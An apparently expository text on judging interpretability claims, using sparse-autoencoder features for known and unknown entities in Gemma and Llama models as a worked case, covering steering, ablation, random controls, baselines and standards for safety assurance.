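This test could use Wikipedia page views to measure fame. Famous names that a model gets wrong should be easy to find, because in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Llama 3 8B was wrong on 48% of the questions about the most viewed subjects.

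**A prediction made in advance.** Ferrando and colleagues correctly predicted that the "unknown" features would be active more often, and the "known" features less often, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This was a sensible check that the features work outside the original dataset, although some of the titles may have appeared in the training data. It doesn't help rule out the rival explanation that the features track familiarity rather than knowledge, because a new song is usually both unfamiliar and unknown to the model.

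The researchers made a riskier prediction that the chat models, when refusing to answer, would use the same features that the autoencoders had learned from the base model. This could have been wrong, because the base model had not had the extra training that teaches a chatbot to refuse.

In one intervention, researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the "unknown" feature's direction to the activations, the model refused to answer nearly every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly.

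They also changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction. If $d$ is that direction, with length 1, this turns each vector $w$ that a part would have written into

$$w-(w\cdot d)\,d.$$

For example, if $d$ is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Refusals fell sharply.

The second experiment is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction. In the first, the added push was about twice as large as the model's usual activations, so it may have caused refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The answers also depended on the exact strength of the push. Asked for the birthplace of a player named Leo Barnhorst, the model responded at strength 400 that it couldn't find any information. At 500, which was within the range the researchers used, it described him as a professional soccer player. *Does the Model Use the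 Feature?* (2026) examines this difference between steering a model and finding its mechanism, and its cases include the same two features.

A project can compare its features' effects with those of a control. Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength, which should not have the same effects. They used this control for refusals and to test part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of them retrieves two of his teams, "Clippers" and "Raptors". If the "unknown" feature interrupts this process, raising it should reduce later heads' attention to the name.

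The best "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature did in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and in all 10 in the Llama model. In Gemma 2 9B, it did so in only 1 of 10, while the second-best "unknown" feature did so in 9 of 10. The researchers report both results, but substituting one feature for another in this way makes an explanation easy to vary. Anyone relying on the second feature should test it again on new names.

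A project can compare its method with a baseline, such as a linear probe trained on the same labels or, even simpler, the length of the name. In the Polish study, the number of pieces into which a model splits a name was alone enough to rank famous athletes against invented ones correctly 61–68% of the time. Ferrando and colleagues' main experiments compare their features with random ones but not with these baselines.

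Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) suggests that controlling refusals may not require an autoencoder. Steering Gemma 4 12B along a single familiarity direction raised its refusal rate on well-known entities from 24% to 100% and lowered it on unknown ones from 73% to zero. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison with Ferrando and colleagues' results. If a baseline did outperform their autoencoder, that would refute a claim that autoencoders are the best tool for finding what the model represents, but it would not necessarily refute their claim about what the model represents.

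The features are clearest in the middle layers, but the study doesn't explain how earlier layers detect that a name is known. It also leaves out entities for which the model got only one fact right, which may be the most interesting cases.

Recognising a name doesn't ensure a correct answer either. The researchers looked separately, in an older Gemma chat model, for signs that the model was about to make an error. The best feature they found ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time, which is well above chance but leaves most of the problem of made-up answers unsolved. The feature was also active on ordinary text about things people didn't know, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

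The first part of the claim would be refuted if the "unknown" feature was inactive on famous names that the model gets wrong and active on obscure names that it gets right, since the features would then be tracking how familiar a name is. The second part would be refuted if removing the direction left refusals unchanged, or if removing a random direction reduced them just as much.

The published study completed the steps on scope, prediction, intervention and control, at least for the smaller Gemma model, and described part of the remainder. It didn't test the familiarity explanation or compare its features with a probe. It also didn't specify which result would have made the researchers give up the claim, although several of their experiments could have produced evidence against it.

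### Standards for different kinds of work

Whether these gaps matter depends on the project's purpose. An exploratory project should state what it claims and where the claim applies, make at least one prediction that could fail, and include a control that could expose an artefact. It doesn't need to outperform a probe or explain everything it finds. Ferrando and colleagues did well by that standard, and the missing comparisons would be good subjects for a follow-up paper.

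People who develop a method make a claim about the method, and one interesting finding isn't enough to support it. They should compare the method with strong, simple baselines on tasks they didn't pick to favour it, and report where it fails. They should also test whether it recovers planted answers. The other tests depend on the method. For autoencoders, Barez and colleagues emphasise whether different seeds produce the same features. For steering, they look for side effects and check whether results hold at different steering strengths. A study with people is worth doing if the method is meant to help people understand something, but matters less if its output goes straight into another program.

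Safety assurance needs the strictest standards because someone will rely on the conclusion. It often requires evidence that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and Orgad and colleagues say that verifying this remains largely unsolved, even with access to a model's weights. Average scores are not enough. Assessors should look for inputs that break the explanation, test the exact version of the model that people will use, and repeat the work when the model changes. Before seeing the results, they should also decide how many failures they will accept.

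Suppose a company wants to use the "unknown" feature to warn users about invented answers. Each day it receives a million questions about named people and things, including 50,000 about names its model has no information on. If the feature is active on 95% of those 50,000 questions and 2% of the rest, an exploratory paper could call that an excellent separation. The company would miss 2,500 questions about unknown names a day and give 19,000 false warnings.

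The company would also need to know which names the warnings missed. If the feature really tracks familiarity, the misses will be concentrated among famous names that the model gets wrong, and an average over all names could hide this. The company would have to test those names separately before relying on the warnings.
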